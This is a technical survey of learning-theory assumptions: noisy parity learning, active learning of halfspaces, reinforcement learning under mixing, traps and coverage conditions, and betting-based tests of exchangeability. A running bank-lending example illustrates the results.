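To learn a parity function, the bank has to find out which attributes count. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 for attributes that count and 0 for the rest. Each file then gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a file with attributes 1 and 2 on has label 1, a file with 2 and 3 on has label 1, and a file with all three on has label 0:

- a₁ + a₂ = 1
- a₂ + a₃ = 1
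- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of attributes 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of attributes. For 20 attributes and uniformly random inputs, 25 files are enough to determine the answer with probability about 97%.

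Wrong labels ruin this method because elimination adds equations together. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of k equations is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ)/2. At η = 10%, the sum of ten equations is right only 55% of the time.

A small parity is still easy to learn. A batch of 25 files has no wrong labels with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so Kearns and Li's method of trying many small batches is practical. With 500 attributes, however, the chance that 500 labels are all correct is about 10⁻²³. By the earlier calculation for random flips, about 1,750 uniform files are enough for ERM to pick out the right parity with 95% confidence, but ERM would have to compare 2⁵⁰⁰ parities. An algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003 takes time 2^O(n/log n), and no known method learns noisy parities in polynomial time at a constant flip rate.

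Methods that improve a predictor step by step fail on parities for a different reason. On uniform inputs, any two different parities agree on exactly half of the profiles. A guess that gets 499 of the 500 attributes right is therefore no more accurate than random guessing, and the learner can't tell that it is close. This is why parities are the main exception to the rule that practical methods have statistical query versions.

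### Uniform inputs and active learning

*Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* rejects only one assumption outright, that inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere. Theorists use it because it simplifies the geometry of halfspaces, which is particularly useful in active learning.

For a cut-off on income, active learning saves labels whatever the distribution. To reach a risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the calculation that gave 60 loans gives about 3,000. An active learner can collect 3,000 applications without outcomes and sort them by income. It can then find the point where defaults stop by repeated halving, which takes 12 labels. As the target risk ε shrinks, the number of labels grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

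Choosing which inputs to label does not always greatly reduce the number of labels needed to learn a halfspace in two or more dimensions. In an example by Sanjoy Dasgupta, the inputs are 1/ε equally probable points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. If at most one point has the label "default", the learner has to ask about nearly all of them to find out which one, if any, so it needs about 1/ε labels.

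Suppose instead that the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the halfspace's boundary passes through the centre. Two such halfspaces whose boundaries meet at an angle of θ degrees disagree on a fraction θ/180 of the inputs, so an angle of 18 degrees gives an error of 10%. Nearly all the disagreement lies in a narrow band around the current boundary, and the fraction of inputs in the band is roughly proportional to the error.

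A passive learner with an error of ε sees an example that exposes a mistake only about once in every 1/ε examples. An active learner that asks only about inputs in the band finds mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however small its overall error. It can therefore halve the angle with a number of labels roughly proportional to d, then repeat the process with a band half as wide. Nine halvings reduce an error of 50% to 0.1%. If d is 10 and each round takes 100 labels, the total is 900, compared with on the order of d/ε, or 10,000, for passive learning. Maria-Florina Balcan, Andrei Broder and Tong Zhang analysed this method in 2007. It still needs many unlabelled inputs, because fewer of them fall in the band as it narrows.

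A standard Gaussian distribution works equally well, since the direction of a Gaussian input is uniform on the sphere and the label from a halfspace through the centre depends only on that direction. With other distributions, most of the disagreement may lie outside the band, or the band may contain most of the inputs, so that questions about inputs in the band are no more informative than questions about random ones. Correlated attributes such as income and debt violate the basic assumption.

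The saving also depends on low noise. Alina Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford proved in 2009 that if the best halfspace has an error of ν, some problems require on the order of (ν/ε)² labels even with active learning. Halving ε then quadruples the number of labels, as in agnostic learning from random examples.

### Inputs that a computer could generate

In *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) assume only that a polynomial-size circuit could generate the inputs from random bits. This assumption, which dates from 1993, is weaker than requiring uniform inputs but stronger than allowing arbitrary ones. They argue that a distribution too complex for any such circuit is unlikely to occur in practice. They object to uniform inputs because they lack the correlations between attributes found in real data.

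They prove that this mild assumption can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed. Their construction uses an exponentially large "evasive" set of inputs. A small circuit can memorise a few members of the set and generate those, but it almost never generates any others. The class consists of all functions that are 0 outside the set and arbitrary inside it. Its VC dimension is the size of the set, so learning it under arbitrary distributions requires exponentially many examples. If a small circuit generates the inputs, a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and predicts 0 for everything else will rarely be wrong, because only a few members of the set occur with any frequency. Blanc and colleagues extend the result to online prediction, where the opponent who picks the inputs has limited computing power.

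The class is artificial, and its functions cannot be computed efficiently. For classes of efficiently computable functions, the corresponding separation depends on two unproved assumptions, one of which is new. Several of the hard problems above also remain as hard in this model, because their inputs are uniform and a computer can easily generate uniform inputs. These problems include noisy parities and the monotone functions in the lower bound of Blum, Burch and Langford.

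## Theory of reinforcement learning: mixing, state distributions and approximation error

A supervised learner takes the distribution of its examples as given, but in reinforcement learning that distribution depends on the policy. If the bank raises the limits on its credit card accounts, it will see more accounts with large balances and learn little about how customers with low limits would have behaved. Langford's three assumptions about reinforcement learning deal with this in different ways. Fast mixing limits how long early actions matter. If the optimal state distribution is known, the learner can use it to choose which states to study. If the approximation error is small everywhere, that choice is unimportant.

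### Mixing time

Suppose a process moves between two rooms and changes rooms with probability 0.001 at each step. After t steps, it is in its starting room with probability ½ + ½ · 0.998ᵗ. This probability approaches one half slowly, and is still 68% after 500 steps and 50.5% after 2,300. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting room hardly matters. Here it is about 2,300 steps if the probabilities must come within 0.005 of their long-run values. A learner that observes the process for only 100 steps has about a 90% chance of never seeing the other room.

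*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of results on Langford's website, connects the mixing assumption with a theorem by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Their 2002 paper, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, uses a weaker condition than the usual one. It defines the return mixing time as the number of steps after which a policy's average reward stays close to its long-run average from every starting state. If both rooms give the same reward, the return mixing time is one step. If one gives 1 and the other 0, the average reward takes about 5,000 steps to come within 0.05 of its long-run value.

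Their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In an unfamiliar state, it takes the action it has tried least. Once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately, it treats the state as known. It then builds a model of the known states, in which a single absorbing state with no reward replaces all the unknown states. From a known state, it makes two T-step plans in this model. One maximises reward, and the other maximises the chance of reaching the absorbing state.

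At least one of these plans must be useful. Suppose the policy that earns the most over T steps in the real process earns nearly all of its reward on paths that stay in the known states. The learner can then find a policy in its model that is nearly as good. Otherwise, a larger share of the reward comes from paths that leave the known states. If that share averages at least 0.05 a step and no reward exceeds 1, the policy leaves the known states with probability at least 5%. The exploration plan leaves them at least as often, up to errors in the model. Each visit to an unknown state brings it closer to being known, so with a finite number of states the exploration eventually ends.

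A T-step plan predicts long-run reward only if the average reward has settled by step T, so the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy whose return mixing time is at most T. The learner need not know T, because it can run the algorithm for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the bound on the number of actions grows like T⁵, so doubling T multiplies the bound by 32. With ten states, T = 500, an accuracy of 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, each state needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to reduce these numbers, and they describe the bounds as far too large to establish practical relevance.

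Some dependence on T is unavoidable. Suppose a learner starts in a state with reward 0 and at each step has a 0.001 chance of moving to a state with reward 1, where it stays forever. The long-run average reward is 1, but any learner waits 1,000 steps on average before it receives any reward.

Many theorems avoid the mixing assumption by discounting, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The learner's horizon is then roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Mixing can still reduce the amount of data needed. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning for Mixing Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) shows that the number of samples grows like t/(1 − γ)² if the process mixes in t steps, compared with 1/(1 − γ)³ in the worst case. For γ = 0.999 and t = 10, that is a hundredfold reduction. There is no reduction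 if the mixing time is as long as the horizon.

### Traps

Suppose the bank's usual way of lending earns 0.5 a month, and it could try a new way. In one possible world, the new way earns 1 a month forever. In another, it bankrupts the bank, which then earns 0 forever. However long the bank lends the usual way, it can't learn which world it is in, so the probability q that it ever tries the new way is the same in both. Compared with the best policy, its expected long-run loss is at least 0.5 · (1 − q) a month in the first world and 0.5 · q a month in the second. These losses add up to at least 0.5, so in one of the worlds the bank's expected long-run loss is at least 0.25 a month.

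Here the bank can at least stay safe by giving up the possible gain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which the learner has no safe choice. It has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without further information it has to guess which to take.

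E³ still has a guarantee when there are traps, but it is much weaker. If long-run reward depends on the starting state, Kearns and Singh judge each policy by its reward from its worst starting state. Every policy earns 0 when it starts in bankruptcy, so the benchmark is 0 and any learner meets it. With discounting, the guarantee is that E³ ends in some state with a policy that is nearly optimal from there. A bank that ends in bankruptcy also meets this guarantee, because all policies are equally good from that state.

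Plaut and colleagues distinguish three ways around the problem. Most theorems assume that the learner can recover from every error, for example because someone periodically resets it. Others assume that it has prior knowledge, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. The third way is outside help. In Xie, Tajwar and colleagues' *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the typical trap is a state in which a robot arm has pushed an object off the table and a person must put it back. Their algorithm learns to avoid such states and requests help when it enters one.

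Plaut and colleagues instead have the learner ask a mentor before it acts in an unfamiliar state. They assume that the mentor's action in one state is informative about similar states. Under this and some standard conditions, they prove that both the average regret relative to the mentor and the frequency of questions fall to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) showed that the total chance of catastrophe can also approach zero. The bound on average regret shrinks slowly when states have many attributes. With n attributes, the bound on total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one attribute and about four million times as many with ten.

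A learner can misjudge even a known trap if its model predicts only average outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments with the same average predictions. For example, a direct crossing might take 20 steps and a detour 24, in an episode of 100 steps. The crossing is safe in the first environment, but in the second it ends in a trap 10% of the time, which raises its average to 28 steps if a failure counts as 100. A planner that uses only the average predictions makes the same choice in both environments, so it loses four steps on average in one of them. A planner that also uses the probability of getting stuck can choose correctly in both.

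### Does rising entropy prevent mixing?

The remark about entropy in *Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* at best partly explains why processes fail to mix. The second law of thermodynamics applies to isolated systems, and neither a credit card account nor a robot with a repair crew is isolated. Moreover, entropy rises as the two-room chain mixes. If the starting room is known, uncertainty about the current room begins at zero and rises towards one bit.

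A process can change irreversibly and still mix. For example, a process that moves once from a state with reward 0 to a state with reward 1, and never goes back, ends up in the same state whichever one it starts in. Mixing fails when a process can end up in any of several parts of the state space, as in "Heaven or Hell", or when it keeps reaching new states.

The second possibility better supports Langford's conclusion. Machines wear out, and customers remember how a bank treated them. Plaut and colleagues hold that in the real world exactly the same state never occurs twice. If so, E³ would never finish learning about any state. But whether states recur depends on their description. If the description includes the date, no state ever recurs, although the average monthly profit may still converge. Langford may well be right that many processes never mix, but showing this requires measurements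 rather than an argument from entropy.

### Knowing where a good policy goes

If somebody can estimate how often a good policy visits each state, the learner can concentrate on the states it visits often. *Policy search by dynamic programming*, by Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, presents a method that uses a separate state distribution for each time step. Suppose the bank plans for 12 months. It starts with the last month, draws accounts from that month's distribution, and finds the policy that earns the most on them. For month 11, it draws accounts from that month's distribution and finds the policy that earns the most over the last two months, given the policy it has already chosen for month 12. It continues back to the first month.

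With two possible actions, each step is an ordinary classification problem. The label is the action with the higher estimated future reward, and a mistake costs the difference between the two. If each step comes within ε of the best choice on average over its distribution, and value means average monthly reward between 0 and 1, then after T months

value of the result ≥ value of any reference policy − Tε − TD.

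Here D measures how far the supplied distributions are from those of the reference policy. It is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states, averaged over the months. If the bank misplaces 0.5% of accounts each month, D is 0.01 and the penalty TD is 0.12. If it misplaces 5%, the penalty is 1.2, which is more than the highest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bagnell and colleagues cite a proof that this dependence on D is the best possible in the worst case.

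In practice, a rough guess at the state distributions may be good enough. One test used McCallum's maze, where a robot sees only which directions are open. No fixed rule from observations to movements solves it. With uniform distributions, the method reached the goal in a total of 55 steps over all starting positions. A second run, based on the states the first policy visited, took 48, compared with 39 for the best policy with unlimited memory. For a simulated walking robot, an existing controller provided some knowledge of where a good policy goes. With distributions taken from that controller, the new policy's cost per step was 31% lower.

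### Conservative policy iteration

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) assumes that the learner can restart the process in a state drawn from a chosen distribution μ. This is possible in a simulator, but a bank can't return a bankrupt customer to last year's balance.

Ordinary policy iteration replaces the current policy with the new one in every state. Conservative policy iteration follows the new policy with a small probability α at each step and otherwise follows the current one. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy does on average in the same state. Let A be the average advantage of the new policy over the states that the current policy visits from a start state drawn from μ. If A is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) raises the value from μ, a discounted average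 of rewards, by at least A²/(8R). The new policy may be worse in some states, as long as it is better on average. α must be small because A is averaged over the states that the current policy visits, and a large change in policy would change how often the learner visits each state.

The method stops when no policy has an average advantage above some small ε. Let d\* be the best policy's state distribution from the real starting point, and d that of the learner's policy from μ. The learner's shortfall from the best policy is then at most

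ε/(1 − γ) · max(d\*/d) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · max(d\*/μ),

where each maximum is over all states. The ratio d\*/μ is the mismatch between where the best policy goes and where the learner starts. It can be enormous.

Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two actions lead left and one leads right, so a learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. If the best policy goes straight to the goal and stays there, it spends 61% of its discounted time at the goal when γ = 0.99. If μ is the long-run distribution of random behaviour, the goal's probability under μ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the ratio of the first figure to the second is about 7 × 10¹⁴.

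A uniform μ reduces the ratio to 31, but the bound on the shortfall is still about 306,000 times ε. If d resembled d\*, the multiplier in the first form of the bound would fall to about 100. A uniform distribution is also a poor choice when there are many states. With 20 yes/no attributes, the ratio can reach a million if the best policy spends nearly all its time in one state.

If μ leaves out states where the best policy spends 0.1% of its time, the ratio is infinite. In policy search by dynamic programming, the same omission makes the distance D about 0.002, and the resulting loss is at most 0.024 over 12 months.

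### A small error in every state

A learner whose value estimates are accurate in every state does not need information about which states matter, but the accuracy required is a problem. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a state now be its total discounted reward, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). Suppose approximate policy iteration estimates the value of its current policy to within ε in every state, then chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

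An action may look too good by γε while a better one looks too bad by γε, so a single choice can lose up to 2γε. The new policy can repeat such mistakes at every step, for a total discounted loss of up to 2γε/(1 − γ). Let e be the old policy's largest shortfall from the best policy, over all states. The improvement step reduces the shortfall by at least a factor of γ, apart from this loss, so the new shortfall e′ satisfies

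e′ ≤ γe + 2γε/(1 − γ).

After many rounds, the bound on the shortfall approaches 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each round can add 1.98 to the shortfall, and the bound approaches 198. No value can exceed 100, so the bound is useless here. It guarantees a shortfall of at most 10 only if the learner estimates values of up to 100 to within 0.0005 in every state.

Approximate policy iteration can still succeed, since the errors may partly cancel or occur where they do not affect the choice of action. But the risk is serious enough that researchers are still working on it. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that approximation errors often lead to poor choices of action and that such methods tend to overestimate. It adds a variant with a lower-bound guarantee to two standard deep-learning methods. In classical control tasks, the modified methods kept that guarantee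 and did at least as well as all the baselines.

### Why good approximations are hard to find

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a good policy can take exponentially many attempts, even when an accurate approximation of the values exists and the learner knows its general form.

Du and colleagues use the example of a binary tree in which each action leads left or right. One final state gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. With 50 levels there are 2⁴⁹ final states, and a learner without further information can only try them one after another. They give each state a random list of features, chosen so that the lists for any two states are almost perpendicular. A linear function whose coefficients match the features of one state is then close to 1 in that state and close to 0 in all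 others. So a linear function approximates the true values well at every level of the tree. But the random features look similar in all states, so they don't help the learner find the state with the reward.

With an approximation error of 0.1 and about 55,000 features, a learner can need on the order of 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about 10¹⁵. This lower bound holds even if the learner knows exactly where each action leads. Learning a linear function with 55,000 coefficients would take far fewer IID examples. According to Du and colleagues, the difficulty is that the learner does not know which distribution of states to fit its function on. If it can watch an expert whose policy is linear in the features, a polynomial number of examples is enough, because the expert's behaviour shows which states matter.

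Earlier work showed that, in processes without randomness, a learner can find the best policy efficiently if some linear function gives the optimal values exactly. Assuming a small error everywhere is therefore much weaker than assuming no error, even though the two cases may look almost the same in a test of accuracy.

### Coverage conditions

Newer theorems often make an assumption about the data instead of requiring accuracy in every state. This is the usual approach in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. The standard coverage condition, concentrability, is that for some constant C, no policy at any time visits any combination of state and action with more than C times its probability in the data. The average error under any policy is then at most C times the average error on the data. If C = 10, an average error of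 0.001 on the data means at most 0.01 under any policy. The learner can make large errors in rare states, but the data have to include every state that some policy can reach. In the row of 50 states, C would be on the order of 10¹⁵ for data from random behaviour.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that concentrability and realizability together are not enough for learning. Realizability means that the function class contains the function giving the optimal value of every action. In supervised learning, good data and a small class containing the right predictor would be enough.

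In the construction, the learner must choose between a safe action with a known average reward of 3/8 and a risky action. The risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, only some of which are reachable. A reachable state leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1, or to Y, which gives 0. An unreachable state leads to Z or Y. The data cover all the intermediate states equally but do not show which are reachable or what reward Z gives.

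| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average reward of the risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The risky action is worse than the safe one in World 1 and better in World 2, but the overall frequencies in the data are the same in both. An algorithm can distinguish the worlds only from repeated records of the same state. Two records of one state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in World 1 and 1/16 in World 2. Such repeats are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states,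 even though C is at most 16 and the class contains only two functions.

The unreachable states cause the problem. A bank might face something similar if it bought another lender's records and could not tell which accounts belonged to customers it could never attract. Removing the unreachable states does not fully solve the problem. In a second theorem, the data come from policies that someone could follow, but the number of samples needed is still very large unless the number of states, C or the horizon is small.

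Stronger conditions do make learning possible. One is completeness, which requires that if any function in the class is used to estimate the values one step later, the action values computed from that estimate and the immediate rewards also form a function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break completeness, whereas in supervised learning a larger class still contains the right predictor. Concentrability and realizability are also enough if the process is deterministic.

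### Data that cover only a good policy

Concentrability requires data on everything that any policy might do. Data covering only what the best policy does would be easier to collect. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that realizability and completeness together are not sufficient under this weaker coverage.

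In the example, one first action leads to state A and the other to state B, each through a large set of intermediate states. At B, a familiar action gives a reward of 1. At A, one of two other actions gives a reward of 1, but the data contain neither. The learner should therefore go to B, but it doesn't know which first action leads there. The correct first action also gives a slightly higher immediate reward, by Δ on average, and detecting this difference takes about 1/Δ² samples. The learner could instead match records of the same intermediate state, which takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of states. With Δ = 0.001 and 10¹² states, either method takes about a million samples. The class contains only four functions, so the learner can know the optimal values almost exactly and still be unable to choose safely.

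Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of making decisions under the remaining uncertainty. That difficulty becomes manageable if, for example, the best action is clearly better than the next best, or if the objective penalises departures from a given reference policy. Completeness can then control the estimation error. They give three conditions for each part, and any of the nine combinations makes learning possible, whereas earlier work had covered only two of them.

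They also reduce the data needed in the case with a reference policy. The previous bound grew like 1/ε⁴ and theirs grows like 1/ε², so for ε = 0.01 the factor falls from 100 million to 10,000. Their analysis extends to Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline method that deliberately makes pessimistic estimates. That method had no such guarantee outside small problems with a separate estimate for every state. The bank would no longer need records of every possible way to manage an account, but would still need records of the best way, and it can't tell from the records alone whether it has them.

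## Statistical tests of the assumptions and their limits

When a reader of *Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* objected that one could test some of its assumptions, Langford offered to take any assumption in the table and any test of it, and build a data source that violates the assumption but passes the test with high probability. He added that some of these failures would be more worrying than others.

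### Data that pass any test

Suppose a test uses 1,000 examples to check whether inputs are uniform on a sphere, and each example is picked at random from a fixed list of ten million points that were drawn uniformly from the sphere. This source can produce only ten million different inputs, so its distribution is far from uniform. But 1,000 draws contain 499,500 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of one in ten million, so the chance of any repeat is below 5%. Without repeats, the examples have the same distribution as fresh draws from the sphere, so no test can distinguish them. A test that passes uniform data 95% of the time therefore passes data from the list at least 90% of the time.

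Labels can also look random when a fixed rule determines them. If we toss a coin once for each entry and store the result as its label, the stored results are a fixed rule, but the labels in a sample without repeats look like pure noise.

The IID assumption is even easier to break, because a source can supply 1,000 independent draws from one distribution and then change just after the test ends. Even a test that never ends can miss a violation. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) describe a series in which the first toss uses one coin and all later tosses use another with a different bias. The series is not exchangeable, but no test can reliably detect this from the single toss of the first coin.

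If the data come from a fixed list of ten million random points on a sphere instead of the whole sphere, the violation is fairly harmless, since a simple rule that is accurate on the whole sphere is also accurate on those points. A change that comes after the test is more worrying. For example, a recession may begin the month after a bank has tested its files. Tests can still refute an assumption, and a good test detects the violations that matter.

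### Betting against exchangeability

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) reviews conformal martingales, a family of tests that check exchangeability as the data arrive, by betting against it.

When a new loan file arrives, the bank first gives every file received so far a strangeness score. Any learning method can supply the scores, as long as they don't depend on the order of the files. In Vovk's example, the score is a file's distance to the nearest file with the same label, divided by its distance to the nearest file with a different label. A defaulted loan that closely resembles repaid ones gets a high score.

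The bank then turns the new file's rank into a p-value, roughly the share of files so far that are at least as strange. If the new file is the third strangest of 100, its p-value is a random number between 0.02 and 0.03. The randomness also breaks ties. If the files are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, and its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the earlier p-values.

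The bank starts with a wealth of 1. Before each file, it chooses a betting function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Once it has the file's p-value, p, it multiplies its wealth by f(p). With f(p) = 1/(2√p), a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25.

If the files are exchangeable, every bet is fair, so the bank's average wealth stays at 1, even if the bank stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). The bank can check its wealth after every file without increasing this risk of a false alarm, whereas repeating an ordinary 5% test on new data would sooner or later cause one.

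On 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a more elaborate bet against exchangeability turned a stake of 1 into 4.71 × 10¹⁸. When the same digits were randomly shuffled, the stake ended at 0.0142. A conventional test on the complete dataset also rejected exchangeability, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the bet showed when a classifier needed retraining (after about 2,400 digits).

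Vovk's other dataset contains 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company. The p-values tended to be too high, meaning new absences were too ordinary. A bet that learned this pattern from earlier p-values ended at 100.5, and a version with different attributes and settings ended at about 3,447. Choosing the most successful bet afterwards would invalidate the guarantee, but the average of several bets is a fair bet.

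Betting against exchangeable data reduces wealth, which delays the detection of a later change. With f(p) = 1/(2√p), the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.19 per file on average, so after 1,000 exchangeable files wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. Suppose a change then confines all p-values to the lower half of the range. The logarithm rises by 0.15 per file on average, and wealth takes about 1,280 files to reach 20. If the change had come at the start, about 20 files would have been enough.

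The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this delay by staking one new unit before every file and adding up the wealth from all the stakes. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, a stake placed at the time of the change grows to that amount after about 60 files, however late the change comes. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm may well come eventually on IID data, though the average wait for one is at least 10,000 files.

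### What the bets can miss

The conformal method has to bet on p-values instead of the data themselves. Suppose the bank bets directly on whether the next borrower will default. To be valid, the bet must not be profitable on average at any constant default rate. If the rate is close to 1, default is almost certain, so wealth cannot rise after a default. By the same reasoning with a rate close to 0, wealth cannot rise after a repayment. Wealth therefore never rises, and the test can't detect anything. Ramdas and colleagues prove this for every such bet on yes/no sequences.

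Conformal p-values avoid the problem because they are uniform whatever the default rate. Ramdas and colleagues instead propose betting against each possible default rate separately and counting only the smallest resulting wealth. The bet against the true rate is fair, and the smallest wealth cannot exceed the wealth from that bet, so the chance of reaching 20 is still at most 1/20. Their test divides the probability of the data under an average of Markov chains by the probability of the same data under the best-fitting constant rate. Ten outcomes that alternate between default and repayment raise this ratio to about 34. The test eventually detects any Markov chain that is not exchangeable.

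Passing a test of exchangeability is not evidence of independence. Loans that share one economy are exchangeable but correlated, so the test's wealth will probably stay low. Ramdas and colleagues call it futile to test IID data against exchangeable alternatives, because by de Finetti's theorem a single exchangeable sequence looks like IID draws. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments* that randomly shuffling a finite dataset guarantees exchangeability but not independence. A bank that shuffles its files before testing them therefore removes the evidence of drift.

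The choice of bet also affects which changes a test can detect. The Simple Jumper, a popular method, bets only on whether p-values are high or low on average. If a change makes half the new files very strange and the other half very ordinary, the average p-value stays at one half and the method may miss the change. Hallberg Szabadváry adds bets on the spread and shape of the p-values.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for text and images in which the bettor learns from past data what kind of change to look for. On three real datasets, the method detected shifts faster than measures chosen in advance. Its control of false alarms is approximate and requires a separate IID sample from before the change. A sample of 30 examples was enough in the experiments.

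Some tests use a finished dataset instead. In *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*, Li, Mueller and Yao (2025) measure the similarity between pairs of examples. They compare the average similarity of pairs within a window, meaning a maximum distance apart in the sequence, with that of all pairs. For IID data, distance in the sequence makes no systematic difference, but if lending conditions drift, loans from the same year will be more alike than loans from different years. Their statistic is based on the largest gap across all window lengths, with each gap weighted by the share of pairs in the window. To estimate how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeatedly multiply each example's estimated contribution by a random number and recalculate the statistic.

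The method works for images and networks as well as numbers, but its false-alarm rate is only approximately correct in finite samples. This test, too, would fail to detect a shared economy that affects near and distant pairs alike.

### A monitor whose scores were not exchangeable

A test can also raise an alarm for a reason that does not matter to its user. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting systems that predicted the next 96 values of a series and used a filter to adjust the predictions as the true values arrived. The errors that guided the adjustments also fed a conformal monitor with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%.

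On five public data streams without injected faults, the monitor raised at least one alarm in each of 135 runs. Unlike the standard construction, this monitor reset its wealth and used a sliding window. However, the standard version, applied to saved errors, also crossed its threshold in all 180 runs.

One cause was the overlap between successive 96-step targets, which share 95 values, so a single unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with a perfectly specified forecaster. When each target had fresh noise, 2 or 3 of 60 runs crossed the threshold, as the guarantee allows, compared with 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped.

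Adaptation was a second cause. In another simulation, the filter was still estimating how noisy the data were, and its scores rose as the estimate converged. All 60 runs crossed the threshold, but only one did when the noise estimate was fixed. Fixing the estimate did not stop the alarms on the real streams, however, and even the errors of the unadjusted forecasting models crossed the threshold. Keeping only every 96th score reduced the share of crossings from about 65% to 4%.

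The alarms were correct in the sense that the scores were not exchangeable. But the users wanted to know about harmful changes, and the monitor could not distinguish these from the system's normal operation. It could also miss a real change, because the filter adjusted to a lasting shift within 96 steps. After that, the filter's errors looked normal again, while the unadjusted model's errors stayed high.

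### Testable learning

No finite sample is large enough to test whether inputs are Gaussian, because any such test would wrongly pass inputs drawn from some fixed list of points. Testing whether n yes/no attributes are uniform takes about 2^(n/2) examples, roughly the number at which repeated examples start to appear. For 100 attributes, that is about 10¹⁵.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, test only what the learning algorithm needs. Their tester-learner either rejects the data or returns a predictor, and must meet two conditions. Soundness, which they call composability, means that for any distribution, the tester is unlikely to accept when the predictor's error exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by more than ε. Completeness, which rules out testers that are sound only because they reject everything, means that the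 tester probably accepts if the inputs do follow the assumed distribution.

The reader who objected to Langford's definition also warned that testing an assumption and then learning from the same data could introduce bias. Soundness already accounts for this, because it limits the probability that the tester accepts and the learner fails.

For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the tester uses moments, which are averages of products of attributes. A standard Gaussian attribute x has an average x² of 1 and an average x⁴ of 3. Whenever x is 3 or more from zero, x²/9 is at least 1, so an average x² of 1 means that at most 1/9 of inputs, or 11%, lie that far out. By the same reasoning, an average x⁴ of 3 lowers the limit to 3/81, or 3.7%. The true Gaussian figure is 0.27%, and higher moments bring the limit closer to it. These limits hold for every distribution with the same moments.

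Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that the low-degree polynomials used in agnostic learning still approximate halfspaces well under any distribution whose low-degree moments are close enough to the Gaussian ones. The tester therefore estimates those moments and compares them with the Gaussian values. Data drawn from a long enough stored list of Gaussian points also passes, as it should, because the learner works on such data. Testing and learning together take n^Õ(1/ε⁴) time for n attributes. A follow-up paper reduced this to n^Õ(1/ε²), which is about the time learning takes without the test.

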